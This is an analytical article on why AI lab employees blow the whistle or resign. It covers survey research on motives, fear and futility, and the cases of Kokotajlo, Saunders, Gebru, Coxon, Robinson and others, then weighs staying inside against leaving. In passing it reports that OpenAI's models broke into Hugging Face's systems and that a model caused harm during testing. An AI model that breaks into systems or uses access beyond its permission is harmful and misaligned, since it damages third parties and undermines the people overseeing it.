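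One of the survey questions behind the concern-for-others score asked whether respondents would stand up for other people's rights even at the risk of ridicule, which is close to asking whether they would blow the whistle. Someone who had reported a problem in the past year would probably say yes. The loyalty score included worries about harming relationships with co-workers, which could reflect fear as much as loyalty. When Dungan and colleagues accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was, concern for others still predicted reporting, but the loyalty result became marginal.

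To deal with the hindsight problem, the researchers asked 150 other workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors in this group, and they predicted intentions to report rather than actual reports. When the same workers then rated 14 possible influences on people at their organisation, concern for others came ninth and loyalty eleventh, well below protection from reprisal and fear of reprisal. If AI employees make the same mistake, they may underestimate how many colleagues would speak up for moral reasons.

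### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what moves whistleblowers and what holds them back, to help governments design an office that receives reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 details.

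The typical whistleblower was well educated, in their forties and in a good position at a large organisation. At least 70 percent were men. At least 90 percent were insiders, and about four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least a third of the whole sample were executives. Rank did not predict reporting in Oelrich's survey, so executives were probably common in the sample because they see more of what goes wrong. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves.

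Many of the results are ranges because the public record is incomplete. For example, 12 of the 30 people clearly doubted that anyone would act on their report, five clearly did not, and Beri and Baker could not tell for the other 13. The share who had doubts is therefore between 40 percent (12 of 30) and 83 percent (25 of 30). Beri and Baker left details blank rather than guess, so the ranges are widest for what people felt before they acted.

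| Motive or deterrent | Yes | No | Unclear | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral motive | 26 | 0 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Financial motive | 8 | 22 | 0 | 27% |
| Social pressure against reporting | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |

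A person could have several motives at once, and at least a third of these whistleblowers had a grudge. The share who seem to have acted for moral reasons alone is very uncertain, somewhere between 7 and 37 percent.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the problem. Between 57 and 67 percent then suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, in 27 to 37 percent of cases, followed by unjust dismissal in 20 to 30 percent. At least four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent, and the rest saw little change.

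Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is unrepresentative. Every case is famous, and every whistleblower got the information to someone. The sample largely omits people whose reports had no effect and people who saw a problem but said nothing. We therefore can't use it to determine how often whistleblowing works, or whether moral motives separate people who report from people who don't. They tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who kept quiet had known and risked, but the information was too sparse to publish.

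Fame probably distorts some results more than others. Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity, as we would expect from a list of famous names. Retaliation may be overrepresented because a dismissal or a death threat can make a case newsworthy. Moral motives may be too, because an organisation that supports whistleblowers has good reason to list admirable ones. Beri and Baker reply that they compared several accounts of each case and looked at what each person stood to gain. They also cite a 2010 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues of whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, whose leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though they could have earned large rewards. That study supports their finding, but it also relied on the whistleblowers' own accounts of their motives.

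Ordinary whistleblowers seem to suffer less retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which oversees the fair treatment of federal employees, has surveyed those employees several times since 1980. In its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), 53 percent of employees who had reported wrongdoing said nothing had happened to them as a result, almost the same share as three years earlier. About 40 percent said nobody had identified them as the source, which partly explains the result. In the 2010 survey, about one third of those who thought they had been identified perceived threats or acts of reprisal, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011).

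An AI researcher who raises a problem with a manager is in much the same position as these federal employees, but one who publicly denounces a famous company is closer to the 30 cases and will probably have a harder time.

### Fear and futility

Witnesses may stay silent because they fear the consequences for themselves or because they think speaking up would change nothing. A law against dismissing whistleblowers may reduce that fear, but it gives witnesses no reason to speak up if they expect their report to go unread.

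Futility is at least as common as fear as a reason for staying silent about everyday problems. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes figures from a Harvard Business Review article. In a 2009 US survey, 26 percent of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared the consequences. At one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for not taking ideas to a supervisor. But these figures include suggestions for improvement, which are usually safer to raise than an accusation.

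Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison, management scholars at New York University, interviewed 40 employees about staying silent at work. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, 85 percent had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a supervisor. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively and that valued relationships would suffer. The belief that speaking up would be futile came third, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*, and fear of retaliation was a separate reason. The leading fear was therefore largely about what colleagues and managers would think, which a law can do little to change.

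Employees who expect managers to ignore them may well be right. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken explain that managers tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate than criticism from their own bosses, and as more of a threat to their power and credibility. Some also assume that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted. Managers with these attitudes set up procedures that keep bad news from reaching them, and employees learn from experience that speaking up is pointless.

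The federal surveys suggest that futility also matters more than fear when employees decide whether to report wrongdoing. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) concluded that employees cared more about what their agency would do with a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. The government bookshop's summary, GPO's *Blowing the Whistle*, adds that employees are more likely to tell management about wrongdoing if they believe management wants to know and will deal with it. These are employees' stated reasons, and saying that they care about results may sound better than admitting fear.

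Two studies of actual reports seem to conflict on how much fear affects real decisions to report. Dungan and colleagues found that fear of reprisal made federal employees less willing to report an imagined case but did not predict whether they had reported a real one. Oelrich found that fear mattered more in real decisions than in imagined ones, about four times as much in his main comparison, though the difference nearly disappeared in one of his alternative analyses.

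Part of the disagreement may come from the questions the studies asked. Oelrich's fear score combined worries about negative consequences at work, a breach of confidentiality, and nobody investigating the case thoroughly. The third is a worry about futility, so his result could mean that fear, futility or both hold back witnesses of real wrongdoing, and we can't tell which from the combined score.

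Dungan's measure of fear has a different weakness. The survey asked how much fear would affect people if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, but the reports had happened in the past year. Someone who spoke up and then lost a promotion might now be more afraid than a colleague who kept quiet, which would hide any difference in fear between them before the report. Witnesses who said protection and anonymity were important to them were also less likely to have reported. These results therefore don't rule out an effect of fear.

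Futility may also be a more common reason for silence than surveys suggest, because people who stay silent for that reason may give a different one. Fischer and colleagues describe a person who has noticed wrongdoing and accepted responsibility for it, but can't think of any way to stop it. To ease the discomfort, the person may decide that it was never their responsibility. If someone later asks why they kept quiet, they may sincerely say that it was another team's job.

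### People who expect to fail

At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported wrongdoing although they doubted that anyone would act. This is direct evidence that a sense of futility doesn't stop everyone from reporting. We can't tell how many people it deters, because the sample has no comparison group of people who stayed silent.

Whistleblowers generally moved from internal reports to outside ones, which suggests that many, like Jeff Morris at the Commonwealth Bank, gave up on one audience and looked for a better one. These 12 people may therefore have been more hopeful than an AI insider who thinks that no manager, regulator or journalist could stop the race between companies.

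In Beri and Baker's data, moral motives include both the wish to stop a harm and the refusal to help cover it up. Only the refusal still gives someone a reason to report when the report is certain to fail, so the high share of moral motives doesn't show whether people would report in that case.

A simple formula helps to show why the difference matters. Suppose that the value of reporting to a particular person is

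*pB* + *M* − *qC*

where *p* is the chance that the report works, *B* is how much the person values that result, *M* is the value they place on having spoken whatever happens, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is its cost. They report if the total is above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 100, *M* is 10, *C* is 40, and the chance of retaliation is 50 percent. If the report has a 20 percent chance of working, the total is 20 + 10 − 20, or 10, and the person speaks up. If it has no chance, the total is 10 − 20, or −10, and they stay silent. If a law then cuts the chance of retaliation to 20 percent, the total for the hopeless report rises to 10 − 8, or 2, and the person speaks up even though they expect to fail. A colleague who has the same fears but cares only about results has an *M* of zero, and would stay silent about a hopeless case under any law that left some risk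 of retaliation.

If this is roughly right, protection should make the most difference among people who expect to fail but have a moral reason to speak anyway. People who care only about results need evidence that someone will act. Nobody seems to have measured all these quantities in the same people, so the formula is only a way of organising the findings. In the closest test, Dungan and colleagues checked whether concern for others mattered more or less in agencies that employees considered fair, and found no sign that it did. But their measure of fairness mostly covered hiring and discrimination, which may be a poor guide to whether an agency acts on reports.

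### Health and careers afterwards

According to Beri and Baker, half of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in Kesselheim's study reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety. With so few people, the true share among similar whistleblowers could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The study also didn't compare them with colleagues who knew about the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, who may have had similar health problems.

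Retaliation is only one possible cause of this distress. Beri and Baker had the impression that whistleblowers were often highly distressed, and note that discovering wrongdoing and deciding whether to report it are stressful in themselves. They think stress also affected whistleblowers' judgement and may be one reason so few sought anonymity. If so, the best time to get advice is before the first report, when the person can still choose how to make it.

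Oelrich cites several studies of what happens to people after they report wrongdoing, including the political scientist C. Fred Alford's 2001 work on whistleblowers. Some lose their jobs, face legal action or are bullied by colleagues. Organisations portray some as mentally unstable, which can be especially damaging for someone already suffering from anxiety or lack of sleep.

The whistleblowers in Kesselheim's study could at least hope for compensation, because they had sued under a US law that lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. An AI researcher who resigns over dangerous but legal conduct has no fraud to sue over, and so no settlement money to make up for lost equity.

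## What AI lab employees who acted gave up, and the reasons they gave

A few AI insiders have publicly explained what they gave up and why. These are real decisions rather than survey answers, and in some cases we know roughly how much money was at stake. But these people knew that journalists, former colleagues and future employers would read their explanations.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

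Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team until April 2024. After leaving, he wrote online that he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do economically valuable work better than people. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over decisions about what was fit to publish.

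OpenAI asked him to sign its usual non-disparagement agreement, and he refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders considering speaking up, estimates that he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. By those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000.

After the news site Vox published an article about the agreements, OpenAI backed down and said it would not take equity from former employees who criticised it. But Kokotajlo had believed he was forfeiting the money, so we should judge his decision by what he expected to lose. If he thought there was a 90 percent chance of losing the $2 million, refusing had an expected cost of $1.8 million. At 50 percent, the expected cost would have been $1 million.

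Signing would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, but it would not have kept him at the company or prevented him from working on AI safety elsewhere. He told TIME that "the stakes are incredibly high", which explains why he wanted to be free to speak. He could keep that freedom without anyone's cooperation, simply by not signing, but it was much less certain that his criticism would make AI safer.

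### William Saunders signs, then speaks anyway

Saunders was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in February 2024 and signed the non-disparagement agreement. Four months later he signed the open letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff and criticised the company in an interview, despite the risk to his equity.

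Besides complaining about OpenAI's priorities, he had lost trust in its chief executive, Sam Altman. He called Altman "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability" and said Altman felt he needed to sit on every group that might oversee him. But a law firm that investigated the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 found that his conduct did not require his removal, and two new OpenAI directors described him as "highly forthcoming".

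Saunders told TIME about questions the company had put off, not about any formal report he had made. He took the risk because he thought it was "more important to have a public dialogue" about what AI companies were doing. He wanted outside oversight strong enough that "it would not matter who is in the CEO's chair". An interview couldn't achieve that alone, but it could help, because regulators and the public can't hold a company to account for things they never hear about.

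### Timnit Gebru's disputed departure

Timnit Gebru co-led the team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had objected and what they had said. If Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave.

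Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but she said the company had fired her. AIWI, which did not ask companies for their side, says Google pushed her out.

On either version, she lost a senior job over a dispute about how Google had reached its decision. Her case differs from the others because she was still bargaining with her employer. Hirschman noted that being able to leave can strengthen a person's voice, but this works only if the organisation would rather make concessions than lose the person. Gebru set conditions, which suggests she thought Google might meet some of them.

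### Jacob Coxon leaves before his shares vest

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X in the week of 7 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the danger but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

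Coxon's posts don't mention any attempt to change either company from within, and he had little time to try at Anthropic, where he gave up all his equity after four months. Giving up the shares made him more believable because, as he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

In his last post, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". With the second question, he challenged the excuse that someone else would do the work, much as Kutz does in his account of complicity.

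But Coxon wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination". He thought an agreement between American companies to slow down had become more achievable because OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

### David Robinson gives up on change from inside

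Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches. He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

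Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Although he had helped to write OpenAI's rules, he thought the main problem was its culture. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He thought this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

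Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson on why he did not try to change the culture himself. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought," he wrote, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Studies of silence at work mostly examine managers who punish or ignore criticism, but Robinson describes a workplace where people hardly had time to criticize.

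Reports of his resignation did not include a figure for his equity. On a standard four-year schedule, seven eighths of his first grant would already have vested, so he probably lost a smaller share than Coxon did. He gave up a senior position at a company where he was one of the longest-serving employees.

J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows Robinson, called him principled and pragmatic. Matias (2026) wrote that people should take notice when Robinson decides that a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". This is a friend's opinion, but it doesn't come from Robinson himself, whose motives are in question.

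Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety from outside OpenAI were a big part of the answer. An essay in a national magazine is a reasonable way to ask for them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a model called Astra that same week because it failed the company's own safety tests. This supports Pusateri's claim and counts against the idea that OpenAI would release any model, however unsafe, but it is weaker evidence against Robinson, whose main example was a model that caused harm during testing, before any decision about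 release.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in the New York Times two days later. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports her fear that OpenAI would repeat Facebook's mistakes. Hitzig also held a junior fellowship at Harvard, so she had a position outside the industry. Her concern was about one business decision, which OpenAI could reverse without waiting for its competitors, so she could more realistically hope for a result than Coxon could.

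Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in the same week. He published his letter to colleagues, in which he warned that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He did write that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

Sharma's sentence is close to Bernard Williams's idea of integrity. He asks for no particular change in the published remarks, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. His resignation therefore looks more like an expression of his values than an attempt to influence a decision, though he may have hoped to do both.

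### Which reasons recur

The table compares what the five main figures risked and whom they hoped to persuade.

| Person | At stake | What happened | Who might act on the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | About $2 million in vested equity | OpenAI promised not to take it | AI companies, regulators and the public |
| Saunders | Vested equity worth millions | OpenAI gave the same promise, which he doubted | Regulators and other outside institutions |
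| Gebru | Her job | She lost it | Google's managers |
| Coxon | All of his Anthropic equity | He lost it but kept his OpenAI equity | Researchers and rival companies |
| Robinson | His job and any unvested equity | He left; the amount is unreported | Outsiders who could change OpenAI's incentives |

Apart from Gebru, these employees were mostly appealing to people other than their own managers. They seem to have lost much of their belief that they could make a difference inside the company, while keeping some hope that outsiders could help.

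These cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people will act when they expect to fail. Saunders, Coxon and Robinson each named something that could still work, though they may have thought they had only a small chance of bringing it about. Kokotajlo's refusal and Sharma's letter are better examples of acts that could be worthwhile whatever happened next, though neither man said he thought the situation was hopeless.

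Several also cited responsibility for safety, often because it was part of their job. Kokotajlo worked on governance, Saunders on controlling future systems, Gebru on ethics, Robinson on safety reports and Sharma on safeguards. Someone whose job is to write the safety report can't easily assume that safety is another team's problem, which makes it easier to take responsibility, the third of Latané and Darley's steps. Of the people described here, only Coxon and Hitzig had jobs mainly about building or selling the models.

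Safety staff may also have taken their jobs because they were already worried, and reporters may find their warnings more newsworthy than an accountant's. The pattern therefore doesn't show that giving an engineer a safety job would make them more likely to speak out.

Loss of trust in leaders was a central reason in 2024. Saunders distrusted Altman personally, and Kokotajlo doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" before he left, as Fortune (2025) reported. Distrust of leaders is less prominent in the two most recent cases. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon and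 Robinson both thought that decent people were working in conditions that made them reckless. With so few cases, the change could be due to chance, but it fits the growing concern about the race between companies.

These people expressed complicity less clearly than other reasons. Coxon came closest, but he raised it as a question to other researchers rather than a confession about his own three years of work. Robinson had written the reports that accompanied OpenAI's launches. Under Davis's theory, that would give him a strong reason to speak, but his published quotations emphasise the danger and the culture more than his own part in them. People may feel complicit but not want to say so in a magazine.

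Support from colleagues was common, though it often became public only afterwards. Kokotajlo and Saunders had fellow signatories, and two Anthropic researchers backed much of what Coxon had said and kept their jobs. We don't know how much private agreement Kokotajlo, Saunders or Coxon could count on before acting, so we can't tell whether it helped them decide.

Employees evidently did not need financial security to act, given how much of his family's wealth Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. They did not need to have another job lined up either. Hitzig had her fellowship, but Coxon was leaving the industry and told TIME only that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection went on to start organisations that try to hold AI companies to account. This suggests that such a career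 is possible, although people who start organisations are also easier to find and write about.

### Publicity, ideology and cheap sacrifices

Sceptics doubt that the people who resigned were as selfless, or gave up as much, as it appears. After Robinson's essay, one online commenter suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have cashed out. 爱范儿 also quotes a harsher comment from the forum Hacker News, that someone who leaves has made enough money in AI and can now say whatever they like about it.

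Asking for disclosure is reasonable because it would help readers judge what a person gave up. Mills points out that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested, so they may have given up less than Coxon did. Wealth explains how someone can afford to leave, but many equally wealthy colleagues have stayed, so something else must explain why some people left.

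Skilled AI researchers can also find other work more easily than most whistleblowers. AIWI's collection includes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. An AI researcher with offers from several companies is in a much better position. But a public warning may reduce that advantage. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he would probably hire Coxon for pretraining work if Coxon were not a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

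That remark comes from *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, in which Goertzel (2026) argues that ideology and planning explain Coxon's resignation. He connects Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose members often worry about AI. Coxon was a fellow at a London college for political technology in 2021, before he worked on advanced AI. Goertzel also repeats a claim that a foundation close to the movement gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022, though he calls the exact amount "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon entered the industry with his beliefs already formed and deliberately chose when to speak.

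Goertzel has worked towards AGI for many years and opposes the movement's views on it, so he isn't a neutral judge. Even if he is right about the history, that doesn't show Coxon was insincere. Coxon doesn't claim in his posts that his work at the companies first convinced him of the danger. Strong earlier beliefs would also fit the research on rescuers and altruists, who often cared about strangers before they had occasion to act on it. His earlier beliefs would matter more if we were treating his fear as independent evidence that AI is dangerous, because someone who arrives expecting a catastrophe may interpret ambiguous events as signs of one.

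The argument that Coxon planned the publicity is weaker. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come". Neither writer can know what Coxon expected, but an earlier resignation supports Lambert's view. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024. Leike's therefore had about 6 million, even though he was much better known inside the industry. Coxon may well have wanted attention, but he had little reason to expect this much.

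He could also have waited two months, collected some Anthropic equity and published the same posts. Losing the equity may have made a better story, and Mills's report did lead with it, but publicity seems an unlikely reason to give up that money.

Robinson acknowledged in his essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said that "The decision to speak out is mine alone". Hiring the firm shows that he wanted people to read his argument, as anyone hoping to change incentives from outside would. It is also a reason to treat his account as a prepared case.

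Rivalry is a more serious concern when a critic joins a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, because Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety. Kokotajlo and Saunders had the opposite incentive, because damaging OpenAI could have reduced the value of their shares. Coxon's remaining OpenAI equity might have gained value if Anthropic alone had suffered, but he criticised both companies and raised the possibility of a temporary ban that would have hurt both.

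None of this proves that the reasons they gave were their real ones. Some of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker describe had a grudge as well as a moral motive, and the same could be true of these employees. The sums of money are slightly better evidence because they show how much a person was willing to risk for what they wanted, but they don't show whether that was a safer world, a clear conscience or admiration.

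### The employees who signed and kept quiet

The largest gap in the evidence concerns employees who did not act. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six with named insiders and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. AIWI found that every named case led to some change at the company. But because all 22 cases involve people who disclosed something, that finding is weak evidence about the effect of a typical warning, and even weaker evidence about why most employees never give one.

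Anonymous sources may also have different motives from people who sign essays, since they can't become famous and they give up less if nobody identifies them. In one of AIWI's cases, from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. An employee hoping to keep the job might make a specific complaint like this, but we know almost nothing about who made it or why.

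Former OpenAI employees who signed the company's agreements may be a better comparison group for Kokotajlo. A post on the online forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, estimated that the agreements had bound more than 500 of them for life. Most presumably faced a choice similar to his, with different amounts of money at stake. Some may have signed because they had no criticism to make, and others because they needed the money or thought that speaking would achieve nothing. Their signatures don't show which reason applied, so in February 2024 Saunders would have looked like anyone else who had signed.

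Researchers could ask these people what they feared would happen to them, what they thought a warning would do, and how much of their wealth was in OpenAI shares. Hindsight would bias the answers, as it did the rescuers', but they would at least come from people who faced the same decision and chose differently.

Belief in the danger probably doesn't reliably distinguish employees who leave from those who stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, replied to Coxon's posts by confirming that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

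## Leaving and speaking out, or staying and arguing from inside

Many employees who share Coxon's fears have kept their jobs, and some believe that staying is the more responsible choice. Their argument has four premises:

1. The company will build the system whether or not I work there.
2. A careful person inside the company can make the system safer.
3. My replacement would care less about safety.
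4. If I leave, I lose access to information and to the people who make the decisions.

The argument also assumes that the employee's work doesn't add more danger than their care removes. That is easier to believe about someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour than about someone who makes them more capable.

### Testing the four premises

The first premise is true of almost any single employee. In a reply to Coxon reported by Nolan, Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. One resignation doesn't remove either motive. But a hundred researchers could each truthfully say that the company would manage if they alone left, even though losing all hundred would delay its next model.

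Whether a careful person makes the system safer depends on the job. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains Joe Carlsmith's decision to leave the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Someone in that job can point to what they changed. Jan Leike's experience at OpenAI was less encouraging. The company had promised his superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research.

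Employees can also believe they have influence when they don't. If a manager adds two weeks of testing after an employee objects, the employee will naturally take the credit, but the company's lawyers may have asked for the same extra testing.

Even employees with real influence inside a lab may not have enough to matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". Employees who think ordinary care can make advanced AI safe have good reason to stay and add to it, but those who think nobody yet has a method that would work gain much less from winning two extra weeks of tests.

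The third premise is about the difference between two people. Suppose a careful reviewer would stop three of the next ten unsafe releases, and a typical replacement would stop two. By staying, the reviewer prevents one unsafe release, not three. People who apply for safety jobs usually care about safety, so the difference may be small. On the other hand, the company may not replace the person at all. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team soon after Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. (Williams's chemist would have a reason to refuse the work even if a worse replacement were certain.)

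Leaving ends an employee's access to test results and draft plans, but not always for good. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. Employees can also lose influence without leaving. CTech reports that OpenAI spread the work of its Preparedness team, which planned for catastrophic risks, among other groups. The company calls this a deeper integration of safety into development, and it may be, but a specialist who used to object on behalf of a dedicated team may now be one member of a much larger group.

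Access is also of limited use to the public if employees can't talk about what they learn. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that he wanted more freedom to publish.

### Credibility, pay and the right moment

A company can point to its safety researchers when it hires and when it asks legislators to trust it. If those researchers lose every important argument, their presence makes the company look safer than it is.

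Pay and loyalty may bias the decision to stay. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually own more shares, so if he is right, money doesn't stop people from seeing the danger. It could still affect how much good they think they do by staying. An employee can believe that AI might kill everyone and keep their shares, but if they decide they would do more good elsewhere, they could have to give up millions. Employees can check for this bias by asking what they would advise someone with the same job and the same evidence at a rival company.

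People who stay can also keep putting off their objections. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the US government during the Vietnam War, described an "effectiveness trap" in a 1968 essay in The Atlantic. Officials with doubts kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next. Promotion makes the trap worse because a senior person has more influence to lose. Growing danger also makes it worse because being close to the decisions then seems more valuable.

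Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave or go public, such as the release of a model that failed the company's own safety tests. They could give the list to a friend outside the company, who couldn't make them act but could ask why they had changed their minds.

### Speaking without leaving

Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed Coxon and stayed. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Marks, who said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that nobody could yet align AI reliably and that the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

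Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's public support for it worked better together than either would have alone. Fortune (2026) counted the resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023, and listed Hubinger's support among the things that made it different. Readers could dismiss Coxon as a junior researcher with a grievance, but Hubinger was describing his own field at a company where he still worked. He would probably have reached far fewer people without a resignation to reply to.

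We can learn less from the two men's example about opposing a decision. In the posts that reporters quoted, neither objected to a particular release or asked Anthropic to stop. Hubinger soon added that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its own risk report and given present models little chance of gaining such power, according to CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Dario Amodei, who also largely agreed with Coxon, then published a plan to keep building, as paddo points out. Anthropic evidently lets its staff say that AI could kill everyone, but we don't know how it would treat a team leader who publicly demanded that it cancel a model.

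In his essay, Thomson warns about tolerated dissent. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the Vietnam War, became the government's in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had objected and his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, but the war continued.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which let him criticise his former employer and still work on safety with access to advanced models. Such a move is useful if Anthropic is much more careful than OpenAI. But if the main danger is the race between AI companies, as Coxon believed, Leike strengthened one of the competitors.

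### When a threat to leave is credible

Employees who stay can also use the possibility that they will leave as leverage. This works only if managers believe that the employee would leave and that losing them would be worse than giving in.

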